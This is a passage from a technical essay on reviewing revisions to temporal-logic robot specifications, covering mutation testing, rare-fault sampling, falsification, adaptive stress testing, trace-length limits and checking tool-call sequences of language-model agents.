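with k alternations. If the lamp and camera are ever on together, that single step satisfies every rival, however large k is. So the rivals agree with the rule on all the traces it allows. In a trace that the rule forbids, the two are never on together, so each alternation needs a step of its own. A forbidden trace of L steps therefore cannot satisfy a rival with more than L alternations. For any finite set of finite traces, a rival with enough alternations fits every label. It still means something different, since it allows a robot that switches the lamp and camera on in turn and never takes a lit photograph.

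### Infinite traces and patterns

A single infinite trace, in which the robot alternates between lamp and camera forever, rules out all these rivals, because the rule forbids it and every rival allows it. But infinite traces are not enough for a slightly longer rule, such as "take a lit photograph, later visit the charger, and later take another lit photograph". Rivals to this rule can replace the first lit photograph with k alternations. If the robot alternates forever, it cannot then visit the charger and take the last photograph, so no single infinite trace rules out all these rivals.

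Ten Cate and colleagues therefore consider transfinite traces, which continue after an infinite stretch. The trace "no p for infinitely many steps, and then p" satisfies "p eventually" but violates "p within n steps" for every n. Nine traces, six allowed and three forbidden, form a teaching set for the rule about two lit photographs. All three forbidden traces are transfinite, and some of the allowed ones are ordinary short traces.

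The general proof relies on the fact that, for formulas built from "eventually", "strictly later", "and" and "or", an allowed trace stays allowed when more propositions are made true or steps are inserted after the first. Each formula therefore has a finite set of minimal allowed traces, and every other allowed trace contains one of them. It also has a finite set of maximal forbidden traces, though these traces may be transfinite. Together, the two sets form a teaching set.

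No robot can produce a transfinite trace, but a pattern can do the same work. A schematic example is a pattern that stands for many finite traces, such as "any number of steps without p, then p". A formula fits a pattern labelled "allowed" only if it allows every trace in the pattern, and one labelled "forbidden" only if it forbids every one. Two patterns are enough for the lamp and camera rule:

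- Allowed: any steps, then a step with both on, then any steps.
- Forbidden: any number of steps, none of them with both on.

| Kind of example | Operators for which every formula has a finite teaching set | Operators for which some formula has none |
|---|---|---|
| Finite traces | "next", "strictly later", "and" | "eventually" with "and"; anything with "until" |
| Infinite traces | "next", "and", "or" | "eventually" with "and" |
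| Transfinite traces | "eventually", "strictly later", "and", "or" | The same with "next" or "not" added |
| Patterns of finite traces | "eventually", "strictly later", "and", "or" | Full LTL, as ten Cate and colleagues believe but have not proved |

Patterns bring back the difficulty that examples were meant to avoid. To approve a pattern, a reviewer has to vouch for every trace it covers, which is close to reading a formula. The two patterns for the lamp and camera, for instance, restate the rule, once for each verdict. There appears to be no user study of schematic examples, so it is unclear whether people judge them any better.

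Even where teaching sets exist, they can be very large. For infinite traces and formulas built from "next", "and" and "or", the proof uses every possible opening of the relevant length, each continued in two ways. With three propositions and five steps, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 openings and therefore 65,536 infinite traces. For transfinite traces, the upper bound on the set's total size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Smaller sets may exist, but a person could not review the ones constructed this way.

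### A preference for simple formulas

Finite sets of examples can identify more formulas if a separate rule chooses among the formulas that fit. Suppose a learning program goes through all LTL formulas in a fixed order, shortest first, and returns the first that fits. Only finitely many formulas come before the target formula, so it is enough to include one trace that distinguishes the target from each of them. Ten Cate and colleagues use this idea to show that every LTL formula has a finite set of examples from which such a program will recover it, and that adding more correct examples will not change the answer.

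Choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples is useful for learning a specification from scratch. It is less useful for reviewing one, because the reviewer already has a formula and wants to know whether it matches the intended rule, which may not be the simplest one. Suppose the formula requires the robot to stay out of the hazard, but the operator wants an exception for fire drills. The formula and the operator's rule agree on every example without a fire drill.

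### Choosing the alternatives deliberately

A reviewer who agrees with a set of examples can rule out only the alternative meanings that would label at least one of those examples differently. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that some formula always fits a finite set of consistent labels, because a formula can record how each allowed trace differs from each forbidden one. If all the examples are allowed, even the formula "true", which allows everything, fits them.

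Saha and colleagues had people judge one of the shortest violating traces for each formula that NeuroSTAR wrote. If people find the trace acceptable, the formula is wrong. If they agree that it is a violation, the formula has passed one test, but Saha and colleagues say this does not show that the formula classifies every trace correctly. A formula that forbids only that trace would also pass.

A reviewer can do better by deciding in advance which mistakes to rule out. Comparing the revision with the old version covers one alternative, and mutation supplies more. A mutant is a copy of the formula with one small change, such as a different operator, a missing clause or a shifted limit. The technique comes from software testing, where programmers usually mutate the program instead of the specification. *MutDafny* (2025), for example, found five weak specifications by inspecting faulty programs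 that the specifications had failed to reject.

For a revised formula, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate the mutants.
2. For each one, search for a trace on which it disagrees with the revised formula.
3. Set aside mutants for which no such trace exists.
4. Show the remaining traces to the reviewer, who labels each one without seeing the formula's verdict.

If the reviewer's label matches the revised formula, the mutant does not express what the reviewer wants. If it matches the mutant instead, the revised formula is wrong, though the mutant may be wrong too.

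#### A worked example

Suppose the revised rule is "whenever the battery is low, the robot is at the charger now or within the next two steps":

G (low → F≤2 charger).

At each step, the robot is away from the charger with a normal battery ("normal"), away from the charger with a low battery ("low"), or at the charger, where the battery no longer counts as low ("charger"). Four traces distinguish the rule from nine mutants.

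| Trace | Revised rule | Mutants that give the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| normal, normal, normal | Allows | "Battery is low" dropped as a condition; "if … then" changed to "and" |
| low, low, charger | Allows | Limit cut to one step; "within the next two steps" dropped; "low" and "charger" swapped |
| low, low, low, charger | Forbids | Limit raised to three steps; limit removed |
| normal, low, low, low | Forbids | "Always" dropped; "always" changed to "eventually" |

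The mutant without "always" allows the last trace because it checks only the first step, when the battery is normal.

A single trace, "normal, low, low, low, charger", could replace the last two rows and save the reviewer one judgement, because the revised rule forbids it and all four mutants in those rows allow it. But a reviewer who thought the trace acceptable would not know whether the limit or the word "always" was at fault. Separate traces make the objection easier to interpret.

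The four traces leave many other mistakes untested. For example, if several robots share the charger, the operator may want each to stay away from it until its battery is low. That operator would agree with the revised rule on all four traces, but the rule also allows "normal, charger, charger", in which the robot occupies the charger without needing it. A mutant with the extra clause "no charging before the battery is low" would have produced this trace, but someone would have had to think of that clause, and the list of clauses a person might forget has no natural end.

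#### Mutants based on real mistakes

Random changes to a formula mostly produce mistakes that nobody would make. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, needed plausible wrong answers for a teaching website, so they turned the known misunderstandings of LTL into rules for changing formulas. Their example is an English sentence that requires the headlight to be on, either at once or later, whenever the engine is running: G (engine → F headlight). Changing "if … then" to "and" gives a poor wrong answer, because nothing in the sentence suggests "and". Better ones are:

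- engine → F headlight, which leaves out "always";
- G (engine → headlight), which leaves out "eventually";
- F (engine → headlight), which confuses the steps to which the rule applies.

Other rules change "until" formulas, for instance by swapping the two sides or dropping the requirement that the left side stop being true.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the website's questions, 530 of them wrongly. The most common misunderstanding, behind 28.68% of the wrong answers, was reading an "always" into a formula that did not contain one. A reviewer with time for only a few examples could therefore start with the mutant that drops "always". Some evidence from another field suggests that mutants based on real mistakes work better. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (2024) reports that faulty programs derived from thousands of students' incorrect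 examples outperformed those that experts had written and refined over several years.

Prasad and colleagues also include a mutator of this kind in PICK's workflow for LTL. It gives the user alternatives that a language model might not have proposed, which partly addresses the problem ARTEMIS had when no plausible candidate was on the list.

The mutation rules should reflect the mistakes that the reviser is likely to make. The website's rules describe people's mistakes, but a program that tightens a specification after failed training is unlikely to misuse "until". It is more likely to cut away too much of a region or add a needless waypoint. For such a program, it would be sensible to have each mutant undo one of the program's changes, so that the resulting trace shows the effect of that change.

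#### Mutants with no distinguishing trace

A program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, so it can detect a mutant that means the same as the original and spare the reviewer from checking it. Such a mutant can still reveal vacuity. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* proves that if replacing one of a requirement's conditions with "false" leaves its meaning unchanged, the requirement holds vacuously in any system.

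Other mutants differ from the original only on impossible traces, as the charger clause did when the charger filled the only doorway. *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024) describes a railway model in which all trains leave a crossing within 122 seconds. Raising the limit to 300 seconds loosens the rule, but no train in the model takes longer than 122 seconds, so no trace distinguishes the two rules. Roy and Huang found a similar case with a simulated taxi. "Deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver the passenger" allow the same possible traces, because a taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up.

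Either version works in that environment, but the choice matters if the environment changes, for example if slower trains begin to use the line. A program should therefore report these mutants separately from the equivalent ones, so that the operator can decide whether the difference might matter later.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

More examples, or a better choice of mutants, can always rule out more formulas. But all these formulas use the same propositions, and the mistake may be in the propositions.

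#### A missing proposition

As Neider and Roy explain, a trace records only which of a chosen set of propositions hold at each step. Suppose somebody has spilled water in the corridor, and the charging robot's vocabulary contains only the corridor, the charger, the goal and the hazard. A run through the water and a run along a dry floor both produce the trace "corridor, charger, goal", so every formula in this vocabulary must give both runs the same verdict. The policy that let members of every band download an album had the same fault. A solver that generates traces from these propositions will never produce one that includes the water.

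A reviewer who watches recordings can notice the problem. If the reviewer rejects the wet run and accepts the dry one, the same trace has opposite labels, and no formula fits both. If both labels are right, the vocabulary lacks something the reviewer cares about. A program should report the conflict and show the two recordings side by side.

Some learning programs would hide the problem instead. Neider and Roy describe methods for noisy data, in which people or sensors sometimes label a trace wrongly. These methods look for a formula that misclassifies as few examples as possible, so they would treat one of the two labels as an error and return a formula that still doesn't mention water.

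Adding "there is water on the floor" to the vocabulary is necessary but not sufficient. The examples also have to include some in which the floor is wet. If the floor is dry in every example, the labels are compatible with any treatment of water, just as they were with any treatment of the override switch in the earlier example. A program can check for this by listing the propositions that never change across the set.

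#### A wrong mapping from states to propositions

A program also has to determine from positions and sensor readings when each proposition is true, and it can get this wrong even if the vocabulary is complete. Suppose "hazard" marks a staircase on a floor plan, but a second staircase was added after the plan was drawn. The rule "never enter the hazard" is what the operator wants, and the operator is right to approve the trace "corridor, charger, goal" as written. But the robot may have driven to the edge of the new stairs while the program recorded "corridor".

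This error occurs before the trace exists, so neither changing the formula nor labelling more traces written in propositions will fix it. Whether a reviewer can notice it depends on how the program draws the examples. If it draws them from the propositions, it will show a robot safely in the corridor, which matches the mistaken label. If it uses camera footage or recorded positions on an up-to-date map, the reviewer may see the stairs.

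The mapping therefore needs examples of its own. The program can show the reviewer a single state with a question such as "Is the robot in a hazard here?" or "Is it plugged in?", rather than a whole behaviour to accept or reject. The most useful states lie just on either side of the program's boundary, such as a robot that only just counts as being at the charger. These states will reveal a misplaced boundary, but the new staircase may be nowhere near one. To find it, the reviewer also needs to see states from all over the building, including places that the program classifies as safe with high confidence.

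## Rare cases and long time horizons

A reviewer may miss the behaviour that matters even if the vocabulary is complete and the map of the building is correct. The behaviour may occur only once in a thousand runs, or only in traces longer than the solver's limit. The reviewer may also be shown the behaviour but miss it because it occurs at step 8,000 of a run too long to follow to the end.

### How samples miss rare faults

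If a faulty behaviour appears in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that N runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^N.

If a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a reviewer who watches twenty clips has a 98% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer would need to watch about 3,000 clips, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds a clip.

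Twenty good clips prove little. By the same formula, a fault that occurs in 14% of runs has a 5% chance of appearing in none of them. As a rule of thumb, N clean runs are good evidence only against faults that occur in more than about 3 in N runs.

Other rare faults can remain after a reviewer finds and fixes one. Suppose a revision has 50 faults, each of which spoils a different 1 in 1,000 runs. Twenty clips have a 64% chance of containing at least one of the faults, but only a 2% chance of containing any particular one. The reviewer will probably find a fault, fix it and feel reassured, even though 49 remain.

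Short clips also miss faults that are common over a working day. A fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step appears in about 1% of 100-step clips but in 63% of 10,000-step runs. This assumes that every step is equally risky, which is often wrong. If a robot uses slightly more charge than it gains, it may work well for 5,000 steps and then stop. Reviewers won't see this in 100-step clips from the start of a run, however many they watch.

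A program can simulate 3,000 runs overnight, evaluate the old and new specifications on each, and show the reviewer only the runs on which their verdicts differ. If the fault changes a verdict, the reviewer then has far fewer runs to watch. But if neither specification mentions dropped parcels, a person has to spot the dropped parcel, which again means spending 25 hours watching the runs.

The probability p depends on the policy and the simulator as well as the specification. For the charging robot that may stop at the charger forever, p was zero under the old policy because that policy always drove on to the goal.

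### Searching for failures

#### Falsification

Random inputs can miss even an obvious behaviour. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Holding the accelerator to the floor breaks this rule. In a 2025 competition, random throttle and brake settings never broke it in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, because they almost never keep the throttle open for long enough.

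Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a rule. It usually relies on robustness, the measure of how far a run is from breaking the rule:

1. Choose an input, such as throttle settings at seven points in time and brake settings at three.
2. Simulate the run and compute its robustness, which here is 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds.
3. Use the results so far to choose an input that should give a lower value.
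4. Stop when the value is negative or the budget runs out.

Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the time limit, so the robustness is 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points gives 120.2 and a robustness of −0.2, which is a violation. A yes-or-no check would have passed both the first run and a parked car, so the search would have had no information that the first run was closer to a violation.

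To review a revision, the program can search for a disagreement instead of a violation. A newly allowed run satisfies the new rule and breaks the old one, so the program looks for a run that makes

min(ρ_new, −ρ_old)

positive, where ρ_new and ρ_old are the run's robustness under the two versions. Suppose someone raises the speed limit from 120 to 125. The near miss scores min(5.4, −0.4) = −0.4, and the full-throttle run scores min(4.8, 0.2) = 0.2, so the second run distinguishes the versions. Swapping the two rules finds newly forbidden runs.

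Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a language model choose the inputs. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives the model the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, some output values from earlier runs, and the moment that determined each robustness value. It came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 rules in a comparison with the tools from the 2025 competition. On six rules, it found a violation in the first simulation every time. The names matter a great deal. A small model given only numbers needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed rule and failed in one of ten attempts, but it needed only 1.4 and always succeeded when it also had the names and the formula. The comparison is one edition out of date, since Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) published the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* in July, covering the next competition.

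The method does badly when robustness doesn't show which changes to the input would bring the system closer to a violation. On two rules about gear changes, LLM-Falsifier found no violation in ten attempts, while a tool called FReaK succeeded every time and needed fewer than ten simulations on average. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness stays at values such as 0.5 while the input changes. A rule made of propositions such as "at the charger" has the same problem unless someone rewrites it in terms of distance.

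The language model's knowledge of what a throttle does is also no help with a less familiar system. On one rule for a neural network controller, random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts, while LLM-Falsifier found one in only one attempt. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations and random sampling to 1,500, but random sampling needed only 39 on average. It seems sensible to include some random runs in any search.

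#### Importance sampling

Falsification can find a failure but doesn't estimate how often it would happen. Importance sampling can do both. It makes a rare event common in the simulator and then corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

w = (the run's real probability) / (its probability in the altered simulator).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

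Suppose a person steps in front of a robot in 1 run in 1,000, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 2. Of twenty runs, ten include the person, and in four of those the robot brakes too late. Each of the four has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 4 × 0.002 / 20 = 0.0004, or 4 failures in 10,000 runs. The reviewer has seen ten encounters in twenty clips, where ordinary sampling would usually have shown none.

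This works only if someone already suspects that the event matters and knows roughly how often it happens. If people actually step out in 1 run in 100, the estimate is ten times too low. The method also misses any event that the simulator doesn't contain.

In long runs, a failure may need several unlikely events in the right order, so making each event more common may still rarely produce the whole sequence. The importance weights also multiply from step to step, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, accept that importance sampling improves on plain random simulation, but object that it ignores how a failure develops over time.

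#### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues train a second agent to make the system fail. At every step, this adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. Its reward has two parts:

- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance x in the state s. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost it more.
- At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the system escaped.

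Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the adversary learns to reach a failure by the most likely path. Without the first part of the reward, the search would return useless failures, because an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that nobody could have prevented.

The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype failed about 1.7 times in 10,000, so a tester would need to run about 17,000 random encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The adversary found failures from 18 of 100 starting situations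 with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. With two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time.

One of the three-aircraft failures came from the way the aircraft coordinate in pairs. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then got the same instruction, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers knew about this problem and were working on it. The 18% and 25% are not failure rates, because the adversary was trying to cause failures.

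Lee and colleagues also built a version for comparing two systems, which is close to what a reviewer of a revision needs. It runs the new and old systems in separate simulators with the same random seed, and rewards the adversary when only the new one fails. From 2,700 starting situations, it returned 27,000 runs, of which 28 showed ACAS X failing where its predecessor did not. The reverse search, for cases where only the predecessor failed, found 39. In some of the 28, ACAS X had warned the pilots later than the old system did. Later warnings reduce unnecessary alarms but leave less time to react. A designer may be happy with that tradeoff, but only after seeing its consequences.

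For a revised specification, the adversary could earn its bonus by finding runs that the new version accepts and the old one rejects. It would need to control the robot as well as the surroundings, because a search with a fixed policy can reveal only what that policy does in unlucky circumstances.

The credibility of a "most likely" failure depends on both the model and the search method. The simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay and never received the early traffic warnings that real pilots get, so Lee and colleagues think sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the tree search Lee and colleagues used. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because the adversary may have missed it.

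Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing also tends to return unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider range of failures. A reviewer with time for ten clips should therefore ask for ten different kinds of failure rather than the ten highest-scoring ones.

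### Faults beyond the solver's limit

A solver doesn't depend on luck to find a difference, but it usually considers traces only up to a set length. With a limit of two steps, the two encodings of "charge first" look identical, because both allow only "charger, goal". The trace that separates them, "goal, charger, goal", has three steps. A reviewer who reads "no difference found" should therefore check what length limit the solver used.

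#### The small-scope hypothesis

The usual defence of a low limit is the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most faults show up on some small input. If that is true, checking every small input is a good use of time. The best-known evidence comes from tests of ordinary programs.

In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues put 200 to 300 small faults into each of ten programs that store data in structures such as lists and trees. They ran each faulty program on every valid input up to a certain size, at most seven elements. This caught more than 90% of the faults in eight of the ten programs. In one of the other two, none of the uncaught changes that they inspected affected what the program did. Testing the same number of inputs, chosen at random from a slightly larger range, caught fewer faults in five programs and more in only two.

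One of their faults shows the risk of stopping too early. It makes a program that removes an item from a tree run forever, but only if a certain loop runs twice, which requires a tree of at least five items. Trees of up to four items exercise every line of the removal code, so a tester who stopped once every line had been run would have missed the fault.

The share of faults caught can also jump. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues repeated the experiment with logic programs for puzzles and planning problems in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (2012). For a labyrinth puzzle, inputs with up to seven objects caught 7% of the faults, and inputs with up to eight caught 94%. For a problem about leaking pipes, the share was 65% with limits of four and five objects, 78% with limits of six and seven, and 83% with a limit of eight. The share twice stayed the same when the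 limit rose by one and then increased at the next step, so a lack of change doesn't show that the limit is high enough.

For 23 of the 31 programs in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021), a testing tool did best with a medium limit, partly because larger limits caused more tests to run out of time. But exposing the faults in at least one program still required lists of eight items.

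Raising the limit on trace length often slows a check less than raising the limit on the number of objects. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) measured this with Alloy, whose default limits are three objects of each type and ten steps. Allowing one more object could make a check at least ten times slower, whereas extra steps added much less time. The defaults kept every check under a minute, but that doesn't show that ten steps are enough.

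It is less clear whether the hypothesis holds for the difference between two versions. *CDDiff* (2014), which describes Maoz and colleagues' tool for comparing class diagrams, suggests that two large diagrams will often differ on a small example. That is plausible for diagrams, but for rules about time, the length of the shortest example that distinguishes two versions depends on the numbers in the rules. "Within 30 steps" and "within 40 steps" agree on every trace of 31 steps or fewer, so a tool with the 20-step cap that ARTEMIS used would treat them as the same requirement. The cap should at least exceed the largest time bound in either version.

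#### When a limit is provably enough

For two formulas on finite traces, a program can calculate a limit on trace length that is sufficient for finding any difference between them. If their automata have m and n states, there are m × n pairs of states. A shortest distinguishing trace never reaches the same pair twice, because removing the steps between the two visits would give a shorter trace that ends in the same pair and so still distinguishes the formulas. If the two formulas differ at all, they therefore differ on some trace of fewer than m × n steps.

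Each encoding of "charge first" needs four states: not charged, charged, finished and failed. Two encodings therefore have 16 possible pairs of states, but only seven are reachable, so a search up to six steps is certain to find a difference if one exists. Adding a model of the environment multiplies the number of pairs. If the building has 1,000 possible states, a search could need up to 16,000 steps to give the same guarantee. Long formulas can also produce enormous automata, so the calculation is most useful for short rules and environments with few states.

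*Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) gives a formula for a cutoff on the number of objects that need to be checked. It proves that, for one restricted class of properties, any property that holds up to the cutoff holds for models of every size. To test whether the cutoff is higher than necessary, the paper lowers it by one for every type of object, which makes the checker miss counterexamples.

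In *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024), the user proposes a cutoff and a way to remove an object from a larger system. A solver then tries to prove that the smaller system can imitate the larger one. If the proof succeeds, any violation in a large system has a counterpart in a small one.

The same idea helps explain why the small-scope hypothesis works so often. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) notes that it would be odd for a five-line program to handle lists of up to 1,007 items and fail at 1,008. For programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of their input, the paper's method can prove that any fault shows up on a small input. Similar reasoning may apply to a robot that patrols identical rooms, but not to one whose battery wears out, because its thousandth round differs from its first.

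No general method can determine whether a limit is high enough. Oetsch and colleagues prove that, even for a simple class of logic programs, no algorithm can always decide whether passing every test up to a given size means that the program is correct. A tool should therefore report its limit with its result, and whether that limit is proven to be high enough or is a guess.

### Runs too long to follow

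Long traces are also hard for a reviewer to follow. Ribaud, Teodorov and colleagues, in *Techniques and Challenges for Trace Processing from a Model-Checking Perspective*, note that counterexamples range from a few steps to millions, far more than a person can analyse. They add that engineers think in terms of the design, while the trace lists low-level changes of state.

Showing reviewers only the part of a long example where something goes wrong can leave out the cause. Suppose a robot passes its charger at step 2,000 with the battery at 30%, enters a long one-way corridor at step 2,600, and stops with a flat battery at step 3,100. A clip of the last 100 steps shows the robot driving normally and then stopping, so the reviewer might blame the motor or ask for a rule against stopping in corridors.

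LLM-Falsifier has a similar limitation when it picks out the moment that determined the robustness. For the speeding car, it picks second 20, when the car is fastest, but the cause is the driver's use of the throttle in the 20 seconds before.

#### Finding the part that matters

Ribaud and colleagues describe a method by Jin, Ravi and Somenzi that divides a failing trace into "fated" and "free" segments. In a fated segment, the system moves towards the failure whatever choices remain, while a free segment contains choices that might have prevented it. In the robot's run, everything after the robot enters the corridor is fated, and the decision to drive past the charger is in a free segment. A reviewer should see that decision as well as the ending.

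After the division, the reviewer still has to judge where the problem lies. Perhaps the corridor should not be one-way, in which case the problem is in the fated part. Or the choice at the charger may have been harmless, and the battery may have run down for some other reason. The method also needs a model of what the robot could have done instead, which a recording alone does not provide.

Another method in their survey looks for similar runs, some that fail and some that don't, and reports what separates them. These runs serve as near misses on a larger scale. If the robot in one run charges at step 2,000 and then gets through the corridor, the reviewer can see why the other run failed without watching all 3,100 steps of either.

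For some rules, a program can safely shorten a trace by merging identical consecutive steps. A formula built only from "eventually", "always" and "until" has the same truth value for "charger, charger, charger, goal" as for "charger, goal", so three thousand steps at the charger can become a single line. Merging is not safe for rules that use "next" or a time limit. It can also hide behaviour that matters to the reviewer but isn't covered by the formula, such as a robot blocking the charger for an hour, so the line should give the number of steps it replaces.

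#### Long runs of language-model agents

Language models that work through tools, such as search engines and file readers, produce long traces too, and people often look only at the result. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example of why the result is a poor summary of the trace. Two agents give the same correct answer to a question about some code, but one searched for the file and read it, while the other answered from memory. If the code had changed since the model's training, the second agent would have given a wrong answer just as confidently.

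Their tool checks rules about the sequence of tool calls, for example that every search must eventually lead to a citation, or that each name in the answer must have appeared in some tool's output. They tested seven models on tasks that required 2 to 50 calls. Every model was weakest at getting the overall order of calls right.

The tool can also intervene during a run. Five of the seven models followed the rules better when the tool blocked a forbidden call with a warning but allowed it if the agent insisted. Four of them did worst when the tool ended the run after repeated violations, since they had no chance to recover.

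A program checks the fiftieth call as reliably as the first, so length matters less for it than for a person. But it can't report a violation of an "eventually" rule until the run is over, because the missing citation might still come. On a long run, the agent may by then have done everything the reviewer wanted to prevent. Changing the rule to "within five calls" would reveal violations earlier, but this is also a revision, so someone would have to check that a citation after six calls is unacceptable.

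Elkoussy and Perez generated most of their rules from reference runs that were correct by construction. Their results therefore measure whether agents follow a procedure, but not whether people could tell from a long trace that the procedure itself was wrong.

#### Reviewing a task in stages

A reviewer can also split a long task into stages and judge each one separately. SpectRL makes this fairly natural, because its specifications translate into a graph of smaller tasks, the same graph that AutoSpec repairs. A staged review could work like this:

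1. Cut the task wherever the robot finishes one subtask and starts another.
2. Write down what must be true at each cut, such as "at the charger, battery above 80%, parcel on board".
3. Generate examples of each stage from the full range of states that meet its starting condition, including awkward ones such as a battery at 81%.
4. Have a program check that every successful run of a stage ends in a state that meets the next stage's condition.
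5. Review any requirement that spans several stages on complete runs, shortened to the events it mentions.

The third step lets a reviewer see late events directly, for example by starting a clip with a worn battery instead of waiting 5,000 steps for the battery to wear out. But the method assumes that the conditions at the cuts include everything later stages depend on. If a wheel works loose in the first stage and no condition covers wheels, every stage may pass even though the whole task fails.

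Small failure rates also add up. If each of 20 stages independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. Twenty clips of any one stage would usually show no failure, so a reviewer could be satisfied with every stage of a robot that fails on nearly one job in five. A program should estimate the success rate of the complete task separately.

The fifth step is easy to skip, but "charge first" shows that skipping it can miss a violation. If the trace "goal, charger, goal" is cut just after the charger, the first clip shows the robot reaching the charger and the second shows it reaching the goal. Both stages succeed, although the strict reading forbids the trace as a whole.
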